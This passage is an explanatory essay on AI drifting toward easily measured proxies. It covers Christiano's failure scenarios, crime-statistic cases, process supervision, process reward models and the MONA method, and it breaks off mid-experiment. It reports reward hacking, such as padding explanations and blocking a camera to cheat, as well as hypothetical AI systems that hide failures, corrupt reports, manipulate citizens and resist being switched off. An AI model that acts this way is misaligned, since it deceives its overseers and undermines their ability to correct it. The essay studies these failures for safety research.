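# Defences against AI steering society toward easily measured goals, and what they cost

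## How measurable stand-ins can displace what people want

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of what they actually want. Schools use exam results as a proxy for learning, governments use GDP as a proxy for prosperity, and police forces use reported crimes as a proxy for safety. Proxies are useful because the real aim is usually slow or expensive to observe. They become misleading when someone finds a way to improve the number without furthering the aim.

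Some AI safety researchers worry that AI will make measurable stand-ins displace what people want much more often. AI makes quickly measured goals easier to pursue, but helps less with goals that nobody knows how to measure. If companies and governments come to rely largely on AI, optimizing proxies could gradually replace human intentions in setting a society's direction, a process called drift toward proxies. Proposed defences range from rewarding AI systems for sound reasoning instead of good results to having human auditors read cases in full, and most have drawbacks.

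The best-known account of the drift is Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The first half of his essay, "You get what you measure", starts with the example of getting a voter, Bob, to vote for a candidate, Alice. Someone could try many persuasion strategies and keep the ones that work, or build a predictive model of Bob and search for actions that lead him to vote for Alice. Both methods need only a score that arrives soon after the action, such as a vote or a poll answer.

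Helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice is a different kind of task. It depends on whether her election would help create the society he wants, and nobody can measure that in time to be useful. The consequences take years, and nobody can observe what would have happened if she had lost. Bob's own opinion of the advice is also a weak check, because a skilled persuader could have shaped it. Christiano thinks such tasks require people to understand what they are doing and why it should turn out well. Data still helps, but people have to know what new data should change.

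He gives five pairs of goals that separate in this way:

| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them find out what is true |
| Making someone feel less uncertain | Adding to what they know |
| Raising reported life satisfaction | Helping someone live a good life |
| Lowering reported crime | Preventing crime |
| Increasing wealth on paper | Increasing effective control over resources |

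Institutions already favour the easily measured goals in the left-hand column. Machine learning strengthens this tendency because it can try an enormous number of strategies against a score and has no comparable advantage where there is no score. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from Ought, a research organisation that worked on AI tools for reasoning, makes a similar distinction by time horizon. A company can easily find out whether people keep watching its videos, but gathering data on a policy's effects over several decades is somewhere between expensive and impossible.

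Outcome-based training exploits this difference by rewarding a system for measured results, however it reached them. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) argued that the pressure to train this way grows as people become less able to follow an AI system's decisions, because it then makes more sense to do what the system proposes and see what happens. But the available objectives, in Ought's words, "don't fully distinguish 'things seem good' from 'things are good'".

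Reward hacking is a small-scale version of that problem. It means scoring well on the reward in a way the designer would reject if they understood it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats an example that Amodei and colleagues made famous in 2016, in which a cleaning robot is rewarded for not seeing any mess, so it closes its cameras. Language models behave similarly. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes at a rate of 0.6%, while a sibling model with more reinforcement learning (training by reward) did so at 13.9%. This comparison covers one model family under one protocol, so it doesn't establish a general rule. The survey also notes that a system can produce the same result without exploiting anything, by neglecting the qualities nobody scored. Much of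 the drift Christiano describes could happen this way, without any event that looks like cheating.

### Reported crime as it comes apart from crime

Police crime statistics show that a measure can diverge from its aim even without AI. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, discusses CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and police activity, and that influences officers' promotion and pay. According to this account, which relies on a podcast, cities at first became much safer, but officers later under-reported crimes to keep one number falling and targeted people of the same age and race as known offenders to keep another rising. In one year New York's reported crime rate was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the true fall was about 40%. By the officers' estimate, crime had still fallen a great deal, but the reported rate overstated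 the improvement.

Washington, D.C. is a more recent and less clear case. According to AP's *Washington crime stats system experienced a ‘systemic breakdown’ of internal controls* (2026), the city's inspector general examined police data from 2015 through 2025 and found that controls on crime reporting had broken down significantly. Since 2013, the department had lacked an independent unit to review its statistics. FOX 5 DC's *Decade-long breakdown in DC crime reporting revealed in inspector general report* adds that no independent mechanism checked whether a crime's final classification matched the officer's written narrative, and that some changes to reports left no trace.

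The inspector general did not find that anyone had deliberately falsified the figures. The Republican majority on a House committee had accused the former police chief of pressing subordinates to lower them. The committee's Democrats replied in *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration’s Attacks* (2025) that crime had fallen significantly since 2023. NOTUS's *Inspection Finds ‘Systemic Breakdown’ in D.C Police’s Crime Reporting* points out that homicides, which are hard to conceal, have dropped every year since then. It is quite possible that crime fell and that the statistics were also poor, but the city could no longer use its own numbers to settle the argument.

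Christiano argues that an AI system optimizing for fewer complaints and a stronger reported sense of security will, early on, achieve much of this by policing well. Eventually it will do so by creating a false sense of security, hiding police failures, suppressing complaints, and finally coercing and manipulating citizens. Clarke adds that people caught the tampering with CompStat because human institutions are at least somewhat interpretable, and that tampering by AI may be harder to catch. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on Clarke's essay, was less sure. He argued that if AI systems replace individual officers and not the whole department, the institution need not become any harder to interpret. Clarke largely accepted the point but noted that competition might push institutions toward less interpretable designs.

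### When the repair is handed over

When a statistic goes wrong today, somebody usually notices and improves matters by changing the metric or adding an audit. Christiano expects this to continue with AI for a while, as people recognise and improve bad proxies and impose ad hoc restrictions on manipulation and abuse. But as the system grows more complex, he expects these repairs to become too hard for human reasoning. People will then turn to trial and error, which requires a score, so the search for better proxies will itself depend on a proxy. Eventually, millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals will oppose large attempts at reform.

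Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) works through this sequence in detail. It is a deliberately bad case in which alignment is somewhat harder than he expects, though society also handles AI more competently than he expects. The early failures are crude. An AI financial adviser puts its client into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output. In a war game, drones let a city fall as long as they can corrupt the communications that would have reported its loss. People fix all of these failures by training on corrected figures, with a large penalty for fraud discovered later, and by adding satellites, more cameras, and audits of the auditors.

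Then the world changes too fast for people to follow. Automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories. Machines build the sensors, and other machines maintain the systems of accountability. When no reports of trouble arrive, people can no longer tell whether that is because there is no trouble. They can use existing sensors to design new ones, but every new sensor has to optimize some metric that people can already measure. Real improvement requires a person to anticipate a problem that no instrument yet detects, and human thought is by now far too slow for that. Asking for warnings does not help much, because an AI watchdog trained to find frightening stories will always find one, and nobody can tell which are real.

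In this account, a system can resist repair without malice. If a system has been driving up reported security, switching it off will make reported security fall, so a system optimizing that number scores better if it stays on. Christiano notes in his talk that a penalty can teach a system either to stop behaving badly or to make sure that no human ever flags the behaviour, and he does not know which one training would produce. How far the resistance goes depends on the system. Clarke imagines a police AI with the narrow task of minimizing complaints by the end of the day, which might simply offer better protection to people who do not complain. A more general system could divide its opponents' attention or cut the funding for research into better goals.

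People would also make it hard to turn back. Clarke lists competition (a police department that gives up its predictive software misses its targets), lobbying by those who profit, honest disagreement about whether anything is wrong when every published figure is improving, and dependence on AI once human skills have lapsed. Christiano expects that states that slowed down would fall behind, and later writing on gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence to automated institutions, covers the same theme. Shah thought dependence and active opposition were the main reasons to expect that society could not turn back.

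Any defence has to address this step. A method that helps people spot a bad metric now is useful, but it fails at the later stage if it depends on understanding that people have since lost, or on an automated auditor that was trained on another proxy.

### Objections, and what the present shows

One reply is that people have coped with powerful optimizers before, and that after decades of computers they have not given up on love or justice because a machine could not calculate them. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical way to solve optimization problems with linear costs and constraints. He later used it to plan his diet, and the first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the options, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he settled for a common-sense diet. On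 this view, people apply a new method as widely as they can, notice where it solves the wrong problem, and stop using it there.

Dantzig could check the menu before eating, but a system that acts on its own can do damage before anyone looks, and its errors may be much subtler than a menu that includes a vat of vinegar. The scenario also concerns a world in which AI runs most of the economy, which has no good precedent. Clarke offers some partial precedents in which people could not easily back out. Farming arguably made the average life worse for thousands of years, yet communities that depended on it could no longer return to foraging. Māori tribes each gained by trading land for guns, but collectively lost much of their control over New Zealand. Clarke calls this kind of reasoning far from decisive, which seems right. The historical objection is a good reason to expect early repairs to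 succeed, but it is weak evidence about repairs that people no longer carry out themselves.

Another objection is that the drift should be visible by now, and some people think it is. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist whom Clarke quotes, argues that recommendation algorithms make users' views more extreme because people with extreme views click more predictably, though others dispute this. There is better evidence for a weaker claim, that AI can raise a measured quantity far more than it raises the output people wanted.

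In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, together raised the number of commits (saved bundles of changes) by 180%. The number of projects rose by 50% and releases by 30%. In four large app marketplaces, total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

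The headline comparison slightly overstates the gap. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article for MIT Sloan, notes that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for autonomous agents, which cannot release software directly. Without those agents, commits rise by 140%, still several times the rise in releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks, which can produce it without anyone gaming a metric. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for reviewing and releasing it. A manager who counted commits could therefore wrongly conclude that output had nearly tripled, but the study is not evidence of reward hacking or of a society pursuing the wrong goals.

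Machine learning has had other weaknesses, such as its need for huge datasets and its poor handling of cause and effect, and each could also be used to predict a bleak future. Measurability usually gets special attention because progress in AI should reduce those other weaknesses, whereas a more capable optimizer does not by itself give anyone a better measure of a good life. This reasoning is plausible but not certain. Capable AI might also strengthen human reasoning enough for people to keep correcting the problems themselves, and several of the defences depend on this.

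### What to ask of a defence

An alignment tax is what a developer or user gives up in performance, speed or money by adopting a safer method. If the tax is too high, a defence that works can still go unused. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates lost performance, development expense and delay before deployment. Leike, who worked on aligning language models at OpenAI, measures lost performance by the extra computation needed to recover it. If the safer model must always produce two answers and keep the better one to match its rival, the tax is 100%. He thought even 10% might be too high in a competitive market. But the tax can also be negative. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, which the company had trained with human feedback, to raw models of similar size that were harder to use.

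Three questions therefore help in assessing each proposal. The first is which failure it blocks. Stopping a system from exploiting its reward on a single task does not correct a government's choice of the wrong target, and fixing either problem does not guarantee that people can still make repairs later. The second is whose judgement it relies on. Where no number captures the aim, a supervisor, an auditor or an AI assistant has to decide what counts as good, and any of them can be mistaken or fail to keep up. The third is what disadvantage its adopter faces compared with a rival who goes without it.

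## Rewarding the process instead of the result

In process-based supervision, a supervisor rewards steps for being sound without looking at how things turned out. The idea is that a system cannot learn to inflate a measure of results if nobody trains it on one. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun made the best-known case for this approach in their 2022 essay for Ought. They place AI systems on a spectrum. At one end, designers optimize a whole system against a final score. At the other, people divide the work into parts they understand and supervise each part directly.

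MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi, is a clear example of outcome-based training. One of its three neural networks predicts how each move changes the state of play, as a model of the game would. That network's internal states need not mean anything to a person, because training adjusts all three networks together to win more reward. Process-based work is familiar outside AI. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, without having watched similar telescopes succeed.

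Supervising a long task this way requires splitting it into short tasks that make sense on their own. For example, a person wondering whether to take iron supplements could clarify the question, search for papers, check each one's relevance and risk of bias, discard the weak ones and summarize the rest. A supervisor can demonstrate or grade each of these steps long before any effect on health appears. Splitting a task is itself a short task, so an AI system could learn to do that too.

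Stuhlmüller and Byun describe three ways to build an AI adviser for a business. An outcome-based adviser trains on returns and learns to pick the trades, product launches and hires that look good in hindsight. A process-based adviser imitates decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor who has examined them with AI tools. A mixed adviser does the same, but when several options look equally good, it picks the one with the best predicted long-term metrics. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect most real systems to be mixed. Using predicted metrics only to break ties could still matter, because a company makes many close decisions and the predictions would push all of them the same way.

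### Testing the premises

The argument assumes that results are unavailable for many important questions, such as what a policy will do over thirty years. This is largely true, though people can sometimes shorten the wait, for example by testing a forecasting method on past events. Process supervision also depends on past results, because supervisors learn what good reasoning looks like from cases where somebody eventually found out the answer. Doctors, for example, trust randomized trials partly because weaker studies have misled them before. Supervisors' judgment is least reliable when the future doesn't resemble those past cases.

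It also assumes that optimizers will game outcome measures, which has strong support. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that a checker that looks only at final answers can give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, explain why judging steps should help. An assistant trained to maximize users' total satisfaction is rewarded for steering them toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users rate each action separately, a later change in their preferences adds nothing to the reward for the action that caused it. The assistant might still change what people want, but training would not push it to do so. This idea later became a training method called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval),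 though the AI researcher Steven Byrnes has questioned how capable such systems could be.

An AI rewarded for its steps instead of its results still has an incentive to please whoever grades them, so this defence depends heavily on whether graders can recognize a sound step in advance. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an optimizer that can improve a computer chip's layout using only measurements such as area and power consumption, whereas a supervisor judging each design choice would need detailed expertise. They conclude that process-based methods can compete in general with outcome-based ones only if people come to understand more, perhaps with help from AI through methods such as amplification and debate.

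Recognizing sound steps is difficult even in school mathematics. Uesato and colleagues discarded about 20% of their human labels because annotators disagreed too often or found the problems ambiguous. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, screened their labellers with 30 test questions and accepted those who matched the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. Supervisors of economic policy would have no comparable answer key to be tested against.

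The last assumption is that tasks can be split without losing what matters. In an early phase of Lightman and colleagues' work, labellers built up solutions one approved step at a time, and many solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable statements that made very slow progress. A company could similarly approve a series of sensible cost cuts and end up unable to make its product. Stuhlmüller and Byun call splitting long tasks the fundamental problem to solve, and do not claim to have solved it.

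Even if all of this holds, the supervisor still has to want the right thing. If police commanders care mainly about reported crime, an AI system that proposes steps they approve of will help them lower reported crime, whether or not crime itself falls.

### Whether either approach sustains itself

Stuhlmüller and Byun call both approaches "attractors", meaning designs that are hard to leave once adopted. With outcome-based training, a team can start with meaningful components and then adjust them all to improve one overall metric. As the metric rises, the components gradually lose their separate meanings, which are hard to restore.

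Their case for a process-based attractor is weaker. They imagine a system in which one part proposes changes and another evaluates the reasons for them. The evaluator rejects any change that would raise some metric but make the system harder to understand. They admit that this works only within individual systems, and only if components with an understandable role can be distinguished fairly clearly from those without one.

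A reader of the Alignment Forum version of Ought's essay asked why anyone under strong pressure to optimize for results would install such an evaluator. The reader thought cheap reuse was a more likely reason for modular systems to win. A robotics company could combine a general vision network with a general action network instead of training a new network for every robot arm. But reusable parts aren't necessarily understandable, so systems could stay modular without staying under human supervision.

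Stuhlmüller and Byun also concede that the history of machine learning is "the bitter lesson of outcomes winning". Computer vision and language processing began with structured systems, and end-to-end training replaced them. In 2022 Stuhlmüller and Byun thought process-based systems were still ahead overall, because most of the world's software used little machine learning. Since then, outcome-based training has mostly gained ground. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) describes training on automatically checked answers as a core driver of progress in reasoning models.

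### Models that grade each step

Much of the research on process supervision concerns a narrower technique, the process reward model, which scores each step of a piece of reasoning, usually in mathematics. An outcome reward model scores only the finished answer. Developers can use scores from either kind of model to choose among several answers or as rewards in training.

The word "process" is misleading here, because researchers define the score in two ways. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses it to mean the probability that a step is correct, but notes that other work treats it as a prediction of eventual success. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adopts the predictive definition, in which the score for step *k* is:

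*r*ₖ = P(correct final answer | question, steps 1 to *k*)

Training on a forecast of the outcome rewards whatever makes a good result more likely, whether or not a supervisor would approve.

Forecasts are popular because they are easy to label. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes the usual method, in which a model finishes a partial solution several times and researchers count how often it gets the right answer. If three of five attempts succeed, the step's estimated chance of being correct is 0.6. *SCAN* (2025) points out that this estimate reflects how well that particular model can continue from the step, because the model might recover from a bad step or make a mistake after a good one.

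In mathematics, scoring a step by the outcomes it leads to often gives much the same result as judging the step itself, because bad reasoning seldom leads to the right answer. In business the difference could be large. If bribing an auditor usually improved a company's accounts, scoring by outcomes would give the bribe a high score. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that when AI agents act in the world, the correctness of a single action is often unclear and has to be estimated from eventual outcomes. Rewarding the process therefore tends to rely on outcomes in the settings where supervisors would most want an independent judgement.

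The early experiments used human judgement of steps. Uesato and colleagues trained a language model on grade-school word problems in several ways. The model got 23.5% of problems wrong when they rewarded only final answers, and 22.3% wrong when they trained it to imitate human solutions. The reasoning differed much more. Among problems with correct answers, the model rewarded for final answers made a mistake along the way 19.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the model trained on human solutions. One solution from the model rewarded for final answers included the statement "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the right number.

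Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder problems and far more labels. A model wrote many solutions to each problem, and a reward model picked the one it rated highest. The reward model trained on human step labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems, clearly beating one trained on final answers. On recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the one trained on final answers. The researchers called this a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performed better.

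However, the experiment used the reward model only to rank finished solutions and never to train the model that wrote them, so it could not show whether a model would learn to exploit the step scores. A reader of the LessWrong post *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* made the related complaint that the results concerned capability and supported safety only by analogy.

### How training combines rewards now

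Published work from 2025 and 2026 mostly relies on outcome rewards where a program can check the answer, and adds other signals where one cannot. The leading companies' training methods are harder to establish. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model with outcome rewards alone. OpenAI is thought to have used process reward models alongside outcome rewards for o1 and o3, but this is inferred from its published research because the company has not disclosed its method.

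A weighted average is a simple way to mix process and outcome rewards. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) sets up a comparison in a small model using *R* = λ*R*(process) + (1 − λ)*R*(outcome), where λ is 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1. Agrawal and colleagues use step scores only when every attempt at a problem fails, because the answer checker then cannot rank the attempts.

Many tasks have no checkable answer, so developers increasingly score responses with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for good work. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the standard reward as a weighted sum, *r* = Σ *w*ₖ*s*ₖ, where *s*ₖ is the score on criterion *k* and *w*ₖ is its weight. An AI judge usually applies the criteria to a finished response, but it can also apply them to the process. In *FaithMed* (2026), a judge grades each step of a medical argument on how well it uses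 the available evidence, and training favours steps that do better than alternatives in similar situations.

Rubrics of this kind come close to what Stuhlmüller and Byun had in mind, because they state what a supervisor considers good work. But once training turns the criteria into a number, that number is another proxy. The survey describes reward hacking as overfitting to a brittle rubric. A longer rubric may leave fewer gaps, but *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) notes that it also requires more calls to the judge.

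Examples of human work can supply some of what a rubric leaves out. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) multiplied the correctness reward by a second model's estimate of the chance that a human had produced the answer. On a number puzzle with a deliberately flawed checker, this raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, while training on the checker alone led to reward hacking. The method needs human examples, which may not exist for the hardest tasks.

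### A process reward with known answers

Normally nobody can tell how much harm a flawed process reward does, because there is no perfect one to compare it with. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a setting that has a perfect one in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. They used access policies, which are rules that decide whether to allow or block an AI agent's action. Each decision depends on ten features, such as the user's role and the target domain. These features have only 124,416 combinations, so a computer can check them all and find every smallest set of features that settles a given decision.

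A language model then had to explain decisions by citing features. Precision (*P*) was the share of cited features that belonged to at least one of these smallest sets. Recall (*R*) was the share of the best-matching set that the explanation covered. The reward was 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. The researchers call this faithfulness, but it measures whether the explanation matches the policy's real reasons, not whether it reflects what happened inside the model.

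The model had 4 billion parameters, which is small, and started with a score of 0.731 on policies that the researchers had kept out of training. After 150 training steps on the exact reward, it scored 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another, a mean of 0.871. The researchers then repeated the training with rewards that they had degraded in specific ways:

| What the reward checked | True score after training |
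|---|---|
| The exact reasons | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| The reasons, as read by an AI judge | 0.865 |
| The reasons under a policy with one rule missing | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| The exact reasons, with 5% random errors per feature | 0.821 |
| The same, with 30% random errors | 0.641 |
| Only whether the decision was right | 0.714 |
| Whether the explanation covered a real reason, ignoring extras | 0.692 |
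| Whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 |

The bottom row shows the clearest case of reward hacking. Adding features to an explanation never makes the cited set less sufficient, so the model learned to pad its explanations. One late explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. In the first of the two runs, the flawed reward reached 0.940, which would have looked excellent on its own, while true faithfulness fell to 0.667.

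Rewarding only the right decision failed differently. The training method compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces the better ones. Nearly every attempt stated the right decision and got full marks, so 137 of the 150 steps gave the model nothing to learn from. Its final score of 0.714 is within the margin of error of its starting score. Outcome training did little harm here, but it taught the model almost nothing about giving good reasons.

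The AI judge did about as well as the exact reward, though the researchers tried only one judge in one run. A reward's effect depended on how it ranked explanations. Before training, the researchers measured each reward's selection error, the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations. This was 0.504 for the decision-only reward, no better than a coin toss, and 0.208 for the reward that encouraged padding. Across the flawed rewards, the damage was roughly proportional to selection error multiplied by the share of training steps that gave any signal. For the same amount of misranking, rewards that overrated explanations did 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them.

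The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. In ten further runs with different software and two models, the padding reward always did damage, but the loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. The researchers could not explain the difference. They also tested the padded model on real public policies, where it got the highest combined score of any version because citing nearly everything happened to raise the score there. An auditor who checked only the overall score could therefore miss this habit.

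They advise testing a process reward on cases with known answers before training on it. That is sensible, and people could do it in medicine or law with cases experts have already settled. For goals nobody knows how to measure, people would have to assume that a judge who ranks the known cases well also ranks cases without known answers well.

### More diligent steps, fewer finished videos

In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained a model on the messier task of editing film trailers, which involved selecting, ordering and trimming shots and adding sound and transitions. An AI judge scored each action during training. The outcome reward came from comparing the model's output with the real trailer, from a different AI judge, or from both, depending on the task.

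The untrained model averaged 0.284 across all tasks. Outcome rewards alone raised this to 0.413, but outcome rewards combined with a fixed-weight process reward raised it only to 0.334. At first the process reward encouraged useful habits, such as looking at more of the footage. Later the process reward kept rising while the outcome score fell. The model kept gathering evidence and often never delivered a video. It ran out of its budget in 44.1% of attempts, compared with 0.3% under outcome rewards alone. Each inspection may have been reasonable on its own, like the steps in Lightman and colleagues' solutions that got stuck.

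The researchers then kept the process reward for the first 20 training updates and reduced its weight to zero over the next ten. The average score rose to 0.447, the best of any method, and only 6.2% of attempts ran out of budget. Nearly all the advantage over outcome rewards came from the longest task, final editing with sound, where the score went from 0.201 to 0.293. Attempts at that task mixed good and bad actions more than attempts at other tasks did, so a single score at the end probably carried little information about which actions to repeat.

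Agrawal and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics. When they replaced the answer checker with a process reward model, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 31% on a set of school problems, compared with 71% under ordinary outcome training. A larger model's score barely dropped. On hard problems, process scores rose while correctness stayed near zero, and a second process reward model, not used in training, scored the same answers very low. Using the step scores only when the checker could not rank the attempts avoided the collapse and improved results on several tests.

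Both remedies need an outcome score to fall back on when the process score goes wrong. Zhao and colleagues knew when to reduce the weight because they could see the outcome score fall. There is no such score to watch for policy questions whose outcomes take thirty years to appear, and Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted process supervision most for those questions.

### What it costs

Judging steps costs more than checking answers. In Uesato and colleagues' experiment, outcome training needed one to four tokens (word fragments) of human-written answer per question, while imitation needed hundreds. Lightman and colleagues collected more than a million step labels. They estimated that showing labellers mainly convincing wrong answers made each label about 2.6 times as useful, but labelling is still expensive, especially where only experts can judge a step.

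Using AI judges makes process supervision less expensive, but doesn't eliminate the expense. Zhao and colleagues averaged three judgements for every action, so a 60-action editing attempt required 180 judgements. Their best model was also more expensive to run because it made almost twice as many tool calls as the outcome-trained one. Estimating step quality from outcomes is even less expensive, but process supervision was attractive because it didn't depend on outcomes, and this method loses that advantage.

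A developer who refuses to use results that are easy to check will probably fall behind. On the three shorter editing tasks, even the best process-based schedule averaged only 0.568, against 0.559 for outcomes alone, and the fixed weight did much worse. A developer who rewards only the process would also give up strategies that work but that no supervisor can yet explain, as in the chip example. Rewarding the process can improve performance when the final result is a poor guide to which steps were good, as it did in final editing and in explaining access decisions.

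Researchers measured those gains on tasks they could score soon afterwards. Nobody has a comparable figure for advice whose effects take decades, and a buyer would also have trouble measuring such advice. The buyer could check an outcome-trained adviser's record on quarterly returns, but would have only the reasoning of a process-based one to go on, and would have to be able to judge it.

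## Short-sighted training guided by human approval

An AI system can learn to set up its own future scores even when every step is scored separately. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards from a whole task, so it will reinforce an early step with a mediocre score if that step makes it easier to score well later. An AI bookkeeper might learn to pick a lenient auditor in January because its accounts will then pass in December.

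*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) removes this connection between steps by training each step only on the reward that arrives with it. Part of that reward is an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be later. The overseer can be a person, a committee or another AI system. An agent (an AI system that acts in a sequence of steps) can still learn long plans this way, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer in advance.

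Christiano proposed the idea in 2014, before it had its current name. His "approval-directed agents" would choose whichever action an overseer would rate most highly, regardless of the action's later results. Shah, the paper's senior author, also co-wrote a blog post called *MONA* with Farquhar and Lindner, and in the comments there he traces his own version of the idea to Christiano.

MONA targets only multi-step reward hacking, in which an undesired strategy earns a high total reward through at least two steps that work only in combination, such as disabling a sensor and then doing what the sensor would have caught. It does not address single-step hacks, in which one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. Farquhar and colleagues consider multi-step hacks more dangerous because a long sequence gives an agent more ways to cheat, its early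 actions can corrupt the evaluation of later ones, and it can end in situations that no overseer has seen. They think a developer who faces only single-step hacks probably has an easier problem.

### From the whole future to the next step

At step *i*, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action with the highest expected value of

*r*ᵢ + γ*r*ᵢ₊₁ + γ²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + …

and so on until the task ends. Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for the current step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The later terms give an action credit for whatever it makes possible. A fully short-sighted, or myopic, learner drops them and maximizes *r*ᵢ alone, which is the same as setting γ to zero.

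Such a learner has no reason to scheme, but it is also useless at most long tasks, because the first step of a good plan rarely pays off at once. MONA therefore adds a term and maximizes

*r*(immediate) + *r*(approval)

The immediate reward is for what the step itself achieves, which is often nothing. The approval reward is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The researchers let the agent run through a whole task, split the record into single steps, add the approval reward to each, and apply a standard training update as though each step were a complete task.

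An agent can learn to act with foresight because optimization finds what leads to reward later, or because an overseer thinks about the future and rewards far-sighted actions. Farquhar and colleagues explain in their post that MONA keeps only the second source of foresight, which is easier for people to understand because it contains only what the overseer foresaw.

The paper includes a short theorem comparing the incentives of ordinary and MONA agents. It uses a causal diagram and counts an agent as having an incentive to control something if the agent's action affects that thing and, through it, the reward that training maximizes. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state of the world and every later reward until the task ends. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the state that its action directly produces, the immediate reward and the approval. It therefore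 gains nothing from tampering with later measurements, but it can still gain from winning over the current overseer, for example by convincing a human rater that an action will turn out well.

The proof traces arrows through the diagram, so its conclusion depends on the diagram being accurate. If later events influenced the approval, the incentive would return. The theorem also describes only what training encourages, and an agent might do other things. It could pick up goals from another part of its training, or by chance take a step that looks good to the overseer and also sets up a hack.

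### Two boxes and a camera

The simplest experiment uses a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole. The agent gains 1 point for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 for each move. The task ends as soon as a camera detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box, push the other in unseen, and then push in the first one too.

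Suppose the intended plan takes 10 moves and the longer plan takes 25:

| Plan | What the agent earns | What the designers think it deserves |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver one box | 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 | 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 |
| Block the camera and deliver both | 2 − 0.25 = 1.75 | 1 − 1 − 0.25 = −0.25 |

The designers count the second box as −1, but the agent never receives that score. A task lasts at most 50 moves, so the longer plan always earns at least 2 − 0.50 = 1.50, while the intended plan always earns less than 1. Ordinary training over the whole task therefore favours cheating.

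A one-step learner gets −0.01 for pushing a box in front of the camera, the same as for any other move that delivers nothing. The extra point comes many moves later, and training does not credit it to that push. But training also does not credit the point for the first box to the earlier moves that led to it, so a one-step learner without approval rarely learns to deliver a box.

The researchers set the approval for each move to the reward that an ideal agent, delivering just one box, could still earn from the resulting position. A move that leaves the agent five moves from finishing gets an approval of 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, or a total of 0.94 after the 0.01 penalty for the move itself. A detour toward the camera that leaves it seven moves from finishing gets a total of 0.92. Training favours the direct move even if the overseer has never thought about blocked cameras, because the detour looks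 like a waste of time.

With this approval, a fully myopic agent behaved as intended, while agents that optimized over longer horizons started blocking the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even with large errors, some horizons gave good results without cheating. The researchers also started one set of runs with a neural network that always cheated, and training with MONA removed the cheating, which shows that the method does more than make cheating harder for agents to discover.

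Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates from data that DeepMind released for the neural-network version. Ordinary training ended with 91.5% cheating and 7.7% intended behaviour, while MONA ended with 0.0% cheating and 99.9% intended behaviour. But the overseer had an unusual advantage in this game because the researchers calculated its approval from the true goal, which nobody can write down for most social aims.

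### Easy tests and hidden information

Farquhar and colleagues also ran two experiments with a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each task had two steps. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also counted toward the first.

In one experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. An AI grader scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score depended mainly on the share of the model's own tests that it passed. This setup imitates a future in which people rely on an AI system to help define how they will measure its work.

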